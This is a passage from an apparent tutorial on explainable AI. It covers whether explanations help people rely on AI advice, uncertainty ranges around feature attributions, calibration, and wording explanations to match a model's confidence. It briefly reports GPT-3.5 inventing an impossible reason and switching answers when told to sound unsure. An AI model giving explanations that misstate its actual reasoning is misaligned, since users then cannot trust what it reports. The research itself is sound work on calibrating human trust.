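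| Doctor's decision without the chart | Top reason in the chart | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Test result | 44 | 2 | Accept |
| Accept | Symptom | 24 | 8 | Accept |
| Reject | Test result | 8 | 1 | Accept |
| Reject | Symptom | 4 | 9 | Reject |

The doctors made 78 correct decisions, but accepting every recommendation would have produced 80. No policy based only on the doctors' decisions could beat 80, because the recommendations they rejected were still right 12 times out of 22. The charts alone could not improve on 80 either. The best policy using both is to reject a recommendation only when the doctor rejected it and a symptom tops the chart, which produces 85 correct decisions. Adding the chart to the doctors' decisions therefore allows five more correct decisions per 100 patients.

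If doctors who see the chart still make only 78 or 79 correct decisions, they are not using information the chart contains. If the combined score had also been 80, no change of layout would have made the chart informative, but the chart could still have helped doctors by drawing their attention to something they had overlooked in the record.

The result depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following wrong advice does twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the charts become useful even on their own. Rejecting all advice whose chart has a symptom at the top does 34 units of harm, compared with 40 for accepting all advice. When people disagree about how harmful each error is, Guo and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation across the possible trade-offs and taking the lowest value.

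Real charts don't fall neatly into two types, so Guo and colleagues group similar records and explanations into clusters. To avoid mistaking chance for information, they learn the best choice for each cluster from half the cases and check it on the other half. They keep the number of clusters that gives the highest score, as long as the score on the first half is less than 0.01 above the score on the second. Clustering can hide details that an expert would notice, so a low estimate does not prove that an explanation is uninformative. If doctors know things that are not in the record, such as how ill the patient looks, the designer has to add the doctors' decisions to the record when calculating the ceiling.

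In Lai and Tan's data on fake hotel reviews, this method showed that highlighted words and similar examples each contained 40–50% of the theoretic value. People were poor at spotting fakes, so the explanations could also add much to their judgment. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with highlighted words and by 8 with examples, but it also rose by 7 with random highlighting. The uncertainty intervals for real and random highlighting overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10 points), so much of the improvement may not have come from the information in the highlights.

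In Bansal and colleagues' experiment on the sentiment of product reviews, the explanations added almost nothing to people's own judgments, with one exception among the book reviews. They changed accuracy by −2 to +1 percentage points. A designer could have predicted this result by first collecting people's decisions without explanations.

For a model that looks for heart problems in chest X-rays, explanations showing the most similar earlier X-rays contained more information than LIME or SHAP explanations, but none of the three added much to the decisions made without them. Those decisions came from rules applied to radiology reports, so how much the explanations would add to a real doctor's judgment is untested.

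### Is checking the explanation worth the effort?

When an explanation contains information that people don't use, the reason may be the effort involved. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. People compare the effort of checking the advice with the benefit of a correct answer. One simple way to write this is that checking pays when

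$$b\,(q-p)>c$$

where *b* is the benefit of a correct answer, *p* the chance of being right by just following the tool, *q* the chance of being right after checking, and *c* the cost of checking. An explanation encourages checking if it lowers *c* or raises *q*. A chart that takes as long to assess as the patient's record does neither.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually set at 80%. The mazes had 10, 25 or 50 squares per side. In pilot tests, people working without the AI were right 83.5% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the recommended exit. If the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

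| Change | Maze | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path added to the AI's answer | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

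If the estimates are in log-odds, as they appear to be, the path cut the odds of following wrong advice in hard mazes by a factor of almost six. It made no detectable difference in easy mazes, which people could solve quickly without it. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected an effect in medium mazes but did not find a clear one. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same path but were harder to follow, and they did not reduce overreliance compared with the bare answer.

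The effect of the bonus helps show why an explanation fails. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time, catching every mistake is worth about 0.2 cents per maze at the low bonus and 10 cents at the high one. People followed wrong advice less often at the high bonus, so at least some of the overreliance at the low bonus came from a lack of effort. A designer could run the same test with doctors by paying some of them more for correct diagnoses of past patients. If those doctors make better use of the same chart, the information was already available, but using it had not been worth the effort.

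In another study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The number of credits they would give up measures how much they valued the explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for the path in mazes of medium difficulty than in easy ones.

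Overreliance in hard mazes fell to 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall, but only 15 people saw this version, and the blue line effectively told them that the AI was wrong. A real system that could mark its own mistakes so reliably could correct them instead. The other explanations were also unrealistically good, because every wrong answer came with a visible error. Before the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried two similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, but stopped them early because they saw no sign of a large effect. They suspect that participants could skim even the longer passages easily enough to manage without an explanation.

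### Can the user verify the answer?

The maze path worked because people could use it to check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations produce complementary performance only if they let people do this. The paper compares this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Coloring a map with only three colors so that no neighboring regions match may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border.

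An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can verify its answers. In Fok and Weld's example, a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy gets help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations always reveal whether the AI is right, the person can accept the correct 10% and solve the rest alone, reaching 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% accuracy.

Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. Explanations allowed verification in five of them, and all five produced complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those cases, people did as well with just the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification when the results were already known. The five successes also involved mazes and question answering, which have definite answers to check.

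A feature attribution rarely allows this kind of check, because a sensible reason, such as sneezing, can accompany a wrong diagnosis. The tool may also give a correct diagnosis for a bad reason, which could lead a doctor to reject it. Fok and Weld therefore consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision. A link to a positive virus test would help the doctor check a flu diagnosis even if the model had never used the test. A complete list of the model's weights would be faithful but would not help the doctor check the diagnosis.

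Whether an explanation lets people verify an answer depends on the question as well as the explanation's format. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source can confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighted praise in a film review can't confirm that the whole review is positive. A path to one exit shows that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to every exit to check which is nearest. Similarly, a doctor choosing between flu and several other illnesses can't verify the choice with a chart that covers only flu.

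Guo and colleagues object that verification is not strictly necessary, because an explanation that is uninformative on its own can still help people decide when to trust their own judgment. In the invented flu charts, for example, knowing only whether a symptom tops the chart doesn't verify anything, but it does show which of the doctors' rejections should stand. The objection is sound in theory, but the experiments give it little support so far. The hotel-review highlights contained information without allowing verification, and they improved accuracy only slightly more than random highlights did.

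### Do users respond to the content or to its presence?

The cost-benefit account assumes that people look at an explanation closely enough to decide whether it is worth using, but many may not. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 online participants to predict which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one round, an explanation included an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation in 44.8% of cases.

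Participants who skipped the explanation were not necessarily careless. In the case with the hidden instruction, the AI agreed with every participant's first answer, and across the study people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. For participants with no experience of AI who saw written explanations, the rates were 77% and 73%. The written explanations persuaded these participants but did little to help them tell right advice from wrong. The same kind of feature attributions had no clear effect on switching when Spillner and colleagues presented them as colored highlights. This suggests that format matters as well as content, although the highlights and the text came from separate rounds with different models.

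Language models raise the same problem when they display their reasoning. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide which job candidates to hire, with advice from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, both the participants and the AI had scores for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality, the most important of the three, and knew that the AI did not have it. They always made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice.

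| Reasoning shown | Agreement when both had the same information | Agreement when only the person knew the personality score | Gain in accuracy from knowing the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2% |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2% |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0% |

Participants followed the AI less once they knew something it didn't, but this drop was smaller when the AI showed its reasoning. Showing three arguments increased agreement no more than showing one. This would be expected if people treat reasoning as a sign of competence instead of weighing its content.

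The experiment had no group that saw meaningless reasoning, so it does not prove that people ignored the content. Chen and colleagues also do not report agreement separately for right and wrong advice. The smaller gains in accuracy are ambiguous too, because reasoning had already slightly improved decisions on the first 20 candidates, leaving less room for a gain afterwards. Chen and colleagues also had a language model condense the original reasoning before participants saw it, and for the extensive version they asked for three reasons in favor of the final decision. The result was a one-sided explanation written to look like thinking in progress. Unedited reasoning, with its doubts and changes of direction, might have had a different effect.

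The flu tool's designer can test for this problem more directly by giving some doctors charts from other patients who received the same recommendation. If these charts increase acceptance as much as the real ones do, the increase doesn't come from the charts' content. The test is worth running because the presence of an explanation doesn't always make people more trusting. In the maze studies, the written directions that people found hard to use did not increase overreliance compared with the answer alone.

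### Can explanations calibrate trust at all?

Some researchers think repairing explanations is a waste of effort. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that post-hoc explanations meant to build or calibrate users' trust in complex models cannot do what their designers want. An accurate explanation of a large neural network is too complicated for users, while one they can understand leaves out or distorts what the network does. They accept that the same techniques can help developers find faults in a model, and they do not object to models simple enough to understand directly.

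Afroogh and colleagues add that users may mistake what matters to the model for a fact about the illness. Suppose the flu model uses the brand of thermometer to correct temperature readings. A SHAP chart may then list the brand among the main reasons for a diagnosis, even though the brand has nothing to do with flu. They would rather have experts test and certify AI systems, just as doctors prescribe acetaminophen because trials have shown that it works, even though they don't fully understand how.

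The maze studies are evidence against the general claim that explanations cannot calibrate trust. The highlighted path was easy to understand and helped people reject wrong advice. It also made their decisions more accurate in hard mazes, which would be unlikely if it had only made them suspicious of all advice. Simplicity conflicts with faithfulness only when an explanation has to help by describing how the AI works, and the path did not need to do that.

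But the maze AI was a simulation with no neural network behind it, and the researchers designed its explanations to expose every error. The studies therefore don't show that a SHAP chart could do the same for a diagnosis. Afroogh and colleagues could also point out that the path worked by letting people verify the answer, which is close to what they recommend. Certification, though, establishes how often a system is right overall. A doctor might learn from it that the flu tool is wrong about 20 patients in 100, but not which 20. Any explanation that helps identify those patients adds information that certification can't provide.

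### Matching the change to the cause

The causes can occur together, so a designer may need to make more than one change. If the chart lacks information that doctors could use, the designer could try ILIV-SHAP, a variant of SHAP that highlights information people have not already taken into account.

| Finding | Likely cause | Changes to try |
|---|---|---|
| Even perfect use of the explanation would add little to users' own decisions | It contains too little information about correctness | Show how uncertain the attributions are, or choose content that users lack |
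| Perfect use would add a lot, and users do better with a larger reward or a simpler format | Checking takes too much effort | Point to evidence that users can check quickly, or show explanations only where they are likely to help |
| Another patient's explanation increases acceptance as much as the real one | Users treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence | Match the wording to the model's confidence, or include reasons against the recommendation |

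## Showing uncertainty in feature attributions

The SHAP chart for the flu patient gives sneezing an attribution of exactly +0.21. A designer who wants doctors to rely less on shaky advice might draw a range around each bar. Whether this helps depends on which uncertainty the ranges measure, because at least three kinds can affect an attribution.

| Kind of uncertainty | Example in the flu tool | What would reduce it |
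|---|---|---|
| Noise in the inputs | The thermometer may be off by half a degree | A better thermometer |
| Instability of the explanation | LIME gives sneezing a different number each time it draws new copies of the patient | More copies |
| The model's doubt about its prediction | The predicted probability of flu is only 56% | A fuller record or a better model |

Only the model's uncertainty about its prediction directly concerns whether the advice is right. The flu patient's Shapley values come from all eight combinations of features, so they have no sampling error. If the record is also accurate, every range on the chart could have zero width. The doctor might take this as certainty, although the model's confidence is barely above 50%. A confident, correct diagnosis can also come with wide ranges if the designer used fewer samples to save computing time.

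### Noise in the inputs

In *Show or Suppress?*, Wang, Zhang and Lim (2021) compared two ways of dealing with unreliable measurements. One is to show how much measurement noise could change each attribution. Using Monte Carlo sampling, the software simulates many readings that the instrument could plausibly have given, recalculates the attribution for each, and displays the spread. For example, if LIME's linear model adds 0.10 to the probability of flu per degree of temperature, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the attribution for temperature has a standard deviation of 0.05.

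The other way is to suppress uncertain features, which means changing the explanation so that it depends on them less. Wang, Zhang and Lim do this by adding a penalty to the loss that LIME minimizes:

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\lambda\sum_d \sigma_d^2\,w_d^2$$

Here *w<sub>d</sub>* is the weight of feature *d* in the linear model *g*, σ<sub>*d*</sub> is the standard deviation of that feature's measurement error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A feature without measurement error incurs no penalty. If temperature varies independently of the other features among LIME's copies, its weight is multiplied by *A*/(*A* + λσ²), where *A* is the weighted sum of squared deviations in temperature, so the weight halves when λσ² equals *A*. Features that vary with temperature can gain part of the weight it loses.

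In one example, a model scores a wine's quality from five chemical properties, and the measurements of alcohol and vinegar taint are uncertain.

| Feature | Ordinary attribution | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol (uncertain) | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| Vinegar taint (uncertain) | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| pH | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Sulphates | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sulphur dioxide | +0.9 | +1.4 |

Wang, Zhang and Lim describe the total as conserved, but in this example it rises from 2.3 to 2.6. The displayed quality score is the average wine's score plus this total, so suppression changes the advice as well as the reasons for it.

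They tested both approaches on crowd workers who played quality inspectors at a winery, and analyzed data from 131 of them. The inspectors had to accept wines that deserved more than 50 points out of 100 and reject the rest. Each person judged 15 wines with one version of the system and 15 with another, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. All predicted scores were between 40 and 60, so the choices looked difficult. Many people in a pilot test had struggled to read plots of the attributions' distributions, so the final screens showed the uncertainty as ± numbers.

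| Version of the explanation | Correct decisions (of 15) | Trust rating (1 = slightly agree, 2 = agree) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attributions | 12.6 | 1.35 |
| Uncertainty shown | 12.0 | No significant change |
| Uncertain features suppressed | 13.9 | 1.92 |
| Suppressed, with the remaining uncertainty shown | 13.6 | 1.87 |

Showing the uncertainty added three seconds to each decision and had no detectable effect on accuracy or trust. Suppression alone made decisions significantly more accurate than ordinary attributions did. The combined version raised trust, but its gain in accuracy over ordinary attributions was not significant.

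Interviews with 12 other people suggest why the ± numbers did not help. One woman expected a low level of vinegar taint to raise a wine's score, but the attribution was −0.1, give or take 1.0. She used the upper end of the range to justify adding a point to her estimate. Another participant became less certain after seeing the ranges, although these only broke down an overall ± figure already on the screen.

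The study can't show whether the higher trust was warranted, because the system's answer was on the correct side of the cutoff for every wine. Anything that moved participants toward that answer therefore made them more accurate. About two thirds of participants who saw suppressed attributions gave estimates closer to the suppressed score than to the original one, so some of the gain may have come from the altered score rather than from a better explanation.

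There is also reason to expect suppression to create unwarranted trust, because it changes the chart but not the model. If the flu model depends heavily on an unreliable thermometer, it will still do so after the designer shrinks the bar for temperature. Wang, Zhang and Lim expect misplaced trust when predictions are wrong, and recommend keeping the ordinary explanation as the main one. But a suppressed explanation has a different purpose, which is to approximate what the model would predict from an accurate reading. In simulations, it was more likely to do this well where ordinary LIME fitted the model poorly.

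A designer who controls the model can instead apply the penalty during training, so that the model itself depends less on noisy features. In the simulations, this produced charts that looked much like those from suppressing the explanation alone. A doctor who sees a small bar for temperature therefore can't tell whether the model relies little on temperature or the chart understates how much it does.

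The simulated readings could help doctors more by showing how often the recommendation changes. If it changes in 300 of 1,000 simulations, the doctor should take the patient's temperature again. If it never changes, thermometer error isn't affecting the recommendation, though the diagnosis may still be wrong for other reasons.

### Instability of the explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate how far LIME's numbers might be from those it would give with an unlimited sample of copies. Their method, BayesLIME, treats the model's prediction for each copy *z* as the linear explanation plus a random error:

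$$f(z)=\phi^{\top}z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The vector φ holds the attributions. Dividing by the closeness weight π allows larger errors for copies that differ a lot from the patient. BayesLIME starts with a prior distribution for φ centered on zero and updates it with the model's predictions for the copies, which gives

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2,\text{data}\sim\mathcal N\big(\hat\phi,\;V\sigma^2\big),\qquad V=\big(Z^{\top}\mathrm{diag}(\pi)\,Z+I\big)^{-1}$$

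where *Z* lists the copies and *I* is the identity matrix. The center of this distribution matches LIME's usual attributions. To get a 95% credible interval for each feature, BayesLIME draws many values of φ, allowing for uncertainty about σ² too, and takes the range that contains 95% of them. BayesSHAP does the same with SHAP's weights. The intervals are wide if there are few copies or if a linear model fits the predictions badly.

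The intervals estimate sampling error well. Slack and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from 100 copies and checked whether they contained the attributions from 10,000 copies. They did 91–97% of the time for BayesLIME and 88–98% of the time for BayesSHAP, depending on the dataset. But this only tests how well the intervals predict what LIME or SHAP would produce with many more copies. The intervals shrink toward zero width as the number of copies grows, even if a linear explanation describes the model poorly. The error term ε captures that mismatch, but a chart with intervals around the bars doesn't show it.

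Slack and colleagues also derived how many more copies are necessary for a given margin *W*:

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

*S* is the number of copies so far, *s*² is the weighted average squared gap between the model and the linear explanation, and π̄ is the average closeness weight. If the designer has 200 copies, with *s*² = 0.01 and π̄ = 0.5, a 95% margin of ±0.02 would take about 570 more copies, and ±0.01 about 2,870 more. The designer can make the ranges as narrow as they like by adding copies, but this doesn't make the diagnosis any more likely to be right.

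A designer should therefore usually run enough copies to make the instability negligible, or leave features unranked when their intervals overlap, instead of asking doctors to interpret the intervals. The user study didn't test how people interpret intervals, because the participants saw none, and they didn't decide whether to follow a prediction. Thirty-one people with a computing background tried to recognize handwritten digits after the researchers had hidden the parts rated most important in an explanation. They made more errors when the explanations came from BayesLIME (30.7%) than from LIME (25.7%), which suggests that BayesLIME identified more informative parts.

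### Too few training cases

If an attribution is fragile because the model learned from few patients, more copies can't help. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen et al., 2026) measures this fragility for decision trees. A decision tree uses a series of questions about patients' records to sort them into groups, called leaves. A patient's predicted probability of flu is the share of training patients in the same leaf who had it.

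Zhu and colleagues ask what would happen if a few more patients of unknown status had been in the training data. If *n* of a leaf's *N* patients had flu, adding *m* unknown patients gives a range of possible probabilities:

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\;\frac{n+m}{N+m}\right]$$

If a leaf's probability is based on 5 out of 8 patients, adding two unknown patients gives a range from 50% to 70%. If it is based on 500 out of 800, the range is only 62.3% to 62.6%. Each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the leaf probabilities. To find its lowest possible value, the algorithm adds the unknown patients one by one, each time to the leaf where they would reduce the attribution most. It finds the highest value in the same way. Another version averages over random placements and gives narrower ranges.

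In one of their cases, a decision tree classified a patient as not diabetic. The main reasons were low blood glucose, with a strength of 0.137 (range 0.133–0.141), and low body mass index, with a strength of 0.130 (range 0.122–0.135). Because these ranges overlap, the chart should not rank glucose above body mass index. Both reasons are clearly stronger than the patient's young age (range 0.053–0.073). The ranges help correct a ranked list of reasons, but they don't warn users that the diagnosis may be wrong. They are only about 0.01 to 0.02 wide, although the tree misclassified 24% of test patients.

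Zhu and colleagues also retrained their models 100 times on resampled data and compared the ranges with how much the attributions varied across the retrained models. The rank correlations were 0.80–0.92 for random forests, which average many trees, but only 0.36–0.57 for single trees. The method keeps the tree's questions fixed, whereas retraining can change them.

In random forests, wider ranges also tended to accompany less confident predictions, with correlations from −0.46 to −0.74. These ranges are therefore a better indicator of the model's uncertainty than BayesLIME's. But the designer can read the model's confidence directly from the forest, and the researchers did not test whether ranges help users identify wrong predictions.

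### Calibrating the probability before explaining it

Cresswell (2025) points out in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* that the probabilities neural networks output are often miscalibrated. An explanation of why the flu model gave 56% is of limited use if only 40% of patients given that probability have flu.

*Calibrated Explanations* (2023), by Helena Löfström, Tuwe Löfström and colleagues, therefore corrects the probability before explaining it. The method uses a set of past cases that the model has not trained on. For each new patient, it fits the correction twice, once as if the patient had flu and once as if not. This yields two probabilities, say 0.60 and 0.50. The distance between them indicates how much one more case would matter, and the method combines them into a single estimate:

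$$p=\frac{0.60}{1-0.50+0.60}\approx0.55$$

To explain the estimate, the method replaces one feature at a time with other values and recalculates the calibrated probability. The attribution for sneezing is the difference between the patient's probability and the average probability across the alternative values. Each recalculated probability has its own lower and upper bound, so the attribution also has a range.

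Unlike BayesLIME, this gives doctors a corrected estimate of how likely the advice is to be right. A narrow range around that estimate doesn't mean the advice is likely to be right. With plenty of past cases, the range around 0.55 might be very narrow because the tool has good evidence that the case is close to a coin toss. Calibration also holds only on average across patients. Cresswell describes a similar limit for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible answers instead of one. The set might contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients overall, but for fewer in some groups.

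### Explaining why the model is unsure

Instead of adding ranges to the reasons for a diagnosis, a designer can show the reasons for the model's doubt. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, do this for neural networks with a method called egRUE. The network first compresses the patient's data into a short summary and then makes its prediction from the summary. egRUE trains an additional network, a decoder, to reconstruct the original data from the same summary. It should do this well for patients like those in the training data and badly for unusual ones. The contribution of feature *j* to the model's uncertainty is

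$$\zeta_j=\big|x_j-\hat x_j\big|\times\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k|\phi_k|}$$

where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the actual value, *x̂<sub>j</sub>* the reconstructed value and φ<sub>*j*</sub> the feature's attribution. A feature contributes a lot if the decoder gets it wrong and the prediction depends on it. The sum of the contributions is the uncertainty score.

In one case, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man. The uncertainty score was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from his smoking. An oncologist said that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and that doctors would need to know how much he smoked. An ordinary attribution could also have put smoking at the top, but as a reason to believe the prediction, whereas the uncertainty attribution pointed to a question the doctor could ask the patient.

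On four medical datasets, egRUE gave a randomly chosen wrong prediction a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one 79–93% of the time. For the two image datasets, Wang, Duell and colleagues had added images from other sources to the test set, which a reconstruction error should be good at detecting because they are unfamiliar. They also prove that the score bounds the prediction error from above and below, but the proof assumes a network with only linear, invertible layers. The bounds can't hold for medical prediction in general, because two patients can have identical records when only one of them has cancer. egRUE would give both the same score, and the model would be wrong about one of them, however familiar their records were.

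Five medical experts tried the method on nine images of blood cells. For each image, they saw the model's classification and uncertainty score and said how much they agreed with the classification. They then saw which parts of the image had caused the uncertainty and said whether their confidence in the classification had changed. Before seeing these explanations, they agreed with wrong classifications in 12 of 30 responses. The explanations tended to raise confidence when the model was right and its uncertainty was low, and to reduce it when the model was wrong and its uncertainty was high.

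Results were mixed when the model was wrong but its uncertainty was low. In four responses, experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the highlighted regions matched the parts they had been unsure about themselves. An explanation of uncertainty can therefore persuade people by seeming sensible, just as an explanation of a prediction can.

Wang, Duell and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved calibrated trust, but the study's design makes this hard to judge. The model was wrong on every image where it was highly uncertain, so an expert who simply became more doubtful whenever the uncertainty was high would have looked well calibrated. The study also had no group that looked at the images a second time without an explanation.

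### Maps of a whole model's uncertainty

Someone choosing which tool to buy needs to judge a model as a whole. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer et al., 2025) tested a method for this called Unsupervised DeepView. It draws a map with one point for each image in a dataset and marks the points where the model's prediction is uncertain or where someone could easily cause an error by altering the image. Beside the map, it shows example images with certain and uncertain predictions.

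The researchers asked 196 people to imagine that they ran a company and needed software to read handwritten numbers. A group of 96 saw only accuracy figures, while the other 100 also saw DeepView maps of two models with equal accuracy. Those who saw the maps put more trust in the model with fewer uncertain points, giving it an average rating of 2.91 compared with 3.51 for the other model (p < .001), on a six-point scale where lower ratings mean more trust.

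Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that DeepView supports trust calibration, because they designed the less trusted model to be more uncertain. However, an overconfident model can also produce a map with few uncertain points. Asked what influenced them most, 36 participants named the number of uncertain points and 29 named the example images. The images could at least show whether the model was uncertain about the right cases, but people who mainly count points would probably trust an overconfident model more than a well-calibrated one.

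Compared with accuracy figures alone, the maps did not make participants more satisfied with the explanation (p = .248) or more trusting of it (p = .648). Newen and colleagues also report as significant that participants mistrusted the maps more, but the p-value was .070. Some participants found the map's colored background confusing. Participants never had to decide whether to follow a prediction, so the study does not show whether such maps affect reliance.

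### Ranges of values that would change the prediction

Ranges can also appear in an explanation without expressing uncertainty. A counterfactual explanation describes an input change that would have led to a different prediction, for example "with a temperature of 37.1, the model would have predicted no flu". An interval counterfactual gives a range instead, such as any temperature from 36.4 to 37.3. The range shows how far the patient is from a different diagnosis and how much the temperature could vary within that diagnosis.

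In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 participants estimating house prices with an AI's help to receive no explanation, feature importance scores, single-point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Participants given interval counterfactuals came significantly closer to the true price than those given no explanation. The differences from the no-explanation group were not significant for importance scores (p = .163) or single-point counterfactuals (p = .079).

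Later, participants could let the AI price a house or price it themselves. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about the house. The groups were equally good at guessing what the AI would predict, so there is little sign that people learned how the model worked from interval counterfactuals.

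Röber and colleagues found no significant differences between the three kinds of explanation, although they say their results clearly show the superiority of interval counterfactuals. They analyzed reliance by counting how often participants chose the AI, not by checking whether they chose it for the houses it priced well. Participants tended to make larger errors on their own than when they followed the AI, so relying on it more was sensible on average. However, the experiment did not test whether they would notice a less accurate model.

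### Narrow ranges around wrong advice

The clearest sign that uncertainty ranges are failing is that doctors follow wrong advice more often when the ranges are narrow. Before showing the ranges to anyone, a designer can check whether this is likely by sorting past patients by the average width of their ranges and comparing how often the tool was right for narrow and wide ranges. The following hypothetical results for 100 patients include the model's own confidence for comparison.

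| Patients | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with narrow ranges | 40 | 10 |
| 50 with wide ranges | 40 | 10 |
| 50 with high model confidence | 46 | 4 |
| 50 with low model confidence | 34 | 16 |

Now suppose doctors accept 90% of recommendations when the display looks reassuring and 70% when it looks worrying. If the display shows the ranges, they accept 80% of both right and wrong advice, so *d′* is zero. If it shows the model's confidence, they accept 81.5% of right advice and 74% of wrong advice, a *d′* of about 0.25. The doctors respond to the display in the same way in both cases, but only the model's confidence is related to the tool's mistakes.

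This failure may not show up in the overall acceptance rate. If the doctors had accepted 80% of all advice before the designer added the ranges, they would have followed 16 of the 20 wrong recommendations. With the ranges, they still follow 16, but these now include nine of the ten with narrow ranges and seven of the ten with wide ranges, instead of eight from each group. The designer would see this change only by counting the two groups separately.

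## Matching the wording of an explanation to the model's confidence

A language model can explain a recommendation in text instead of a chart, and the wording can express the model's confidence. For example, a doctor might read "I am sure that this is flu" when the model's confidence is high and "I am not sure that this is flu" when it is low.

### From a probability to a sentence

The designer first needs an estimate of the model's confidence. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it has to choose from a few fixed answers, the designer can take the probabilities of those answers and scale them to add up to one. For an open question, the designer can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "true". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used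 both methods. If the designer has no access to these probabilities, they can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but Steyvers and colleagues note that this tends to be less accurate.

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) improves the calibration of a model's stated confidence without retraining the model. The model first plays a game that scores its confidence on practice questions. It then receives a summary of where it was over- or underconfident before each new question. Across four models, this cut the average calibration error by 58% compared with no correction.

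The designer then checks the estimate against past cases and corrects it if necessary. A simple rule turns the corrected estimate into wording. Finally, the language model rewrites the explanation, with instructions to keep the answer and use that wording.

Suppose the flu tool recommends the same diagnosis for two patients. The designer chose the wording "not sure" for confidence up to 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 90% and "sure" above that.

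| Step | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of "flu" and "no flu" | 0.44 and 0.36 | 0.76 and 0.04 |
| Confidence in "flu" | 0.44/0.80 = 55% | 0.76/0.80 = 95% |
| Similar past recommendations that were right | 55 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Explanation | "I am not sure that this is flu. The patient is sneezing and has a headache, but is not tired." | "I am sure that this is flu. The patient is sneezing and exhausted, and has a headache." |

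If only 80 of the 100 past recommendations made with 95% confidence were right, the designer should treat 95% as 80% and begin the second explanation with "I am somewhat sure".

The best cutoffs depend on the model and the task. In Steyvers and colleagues' data, 65% and 75% worked best for GPT-3.5, but 50% and 70% worked best for PaLM2. An answer with 55% confidence would therefore be worded as "not sure" for GPT-3.5 and "somewhat sure" for PaLM2. Their questions had four options, so 55% was far better than chance, but it would be only slightly better than chance with two possible diagnoses.

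Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the content of its explanation. Steyvers and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about two carts that collide and stick together, and it correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Told to explain why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A shorter version ended by recommending a different answer. When the researchers had the model rewrite its original explanation in a less certain tone, the reasons stayed the same. Rewriting is therefore safer, but the designer should still check that the new text recommends the same diagnosis.

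### How well users judge a model's answers

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's confidence its explanations convey. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

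In the first experiment, 122 people read ordinary explanations. In the second, the other 179 read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence, regardless of the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings in which they happened to match.

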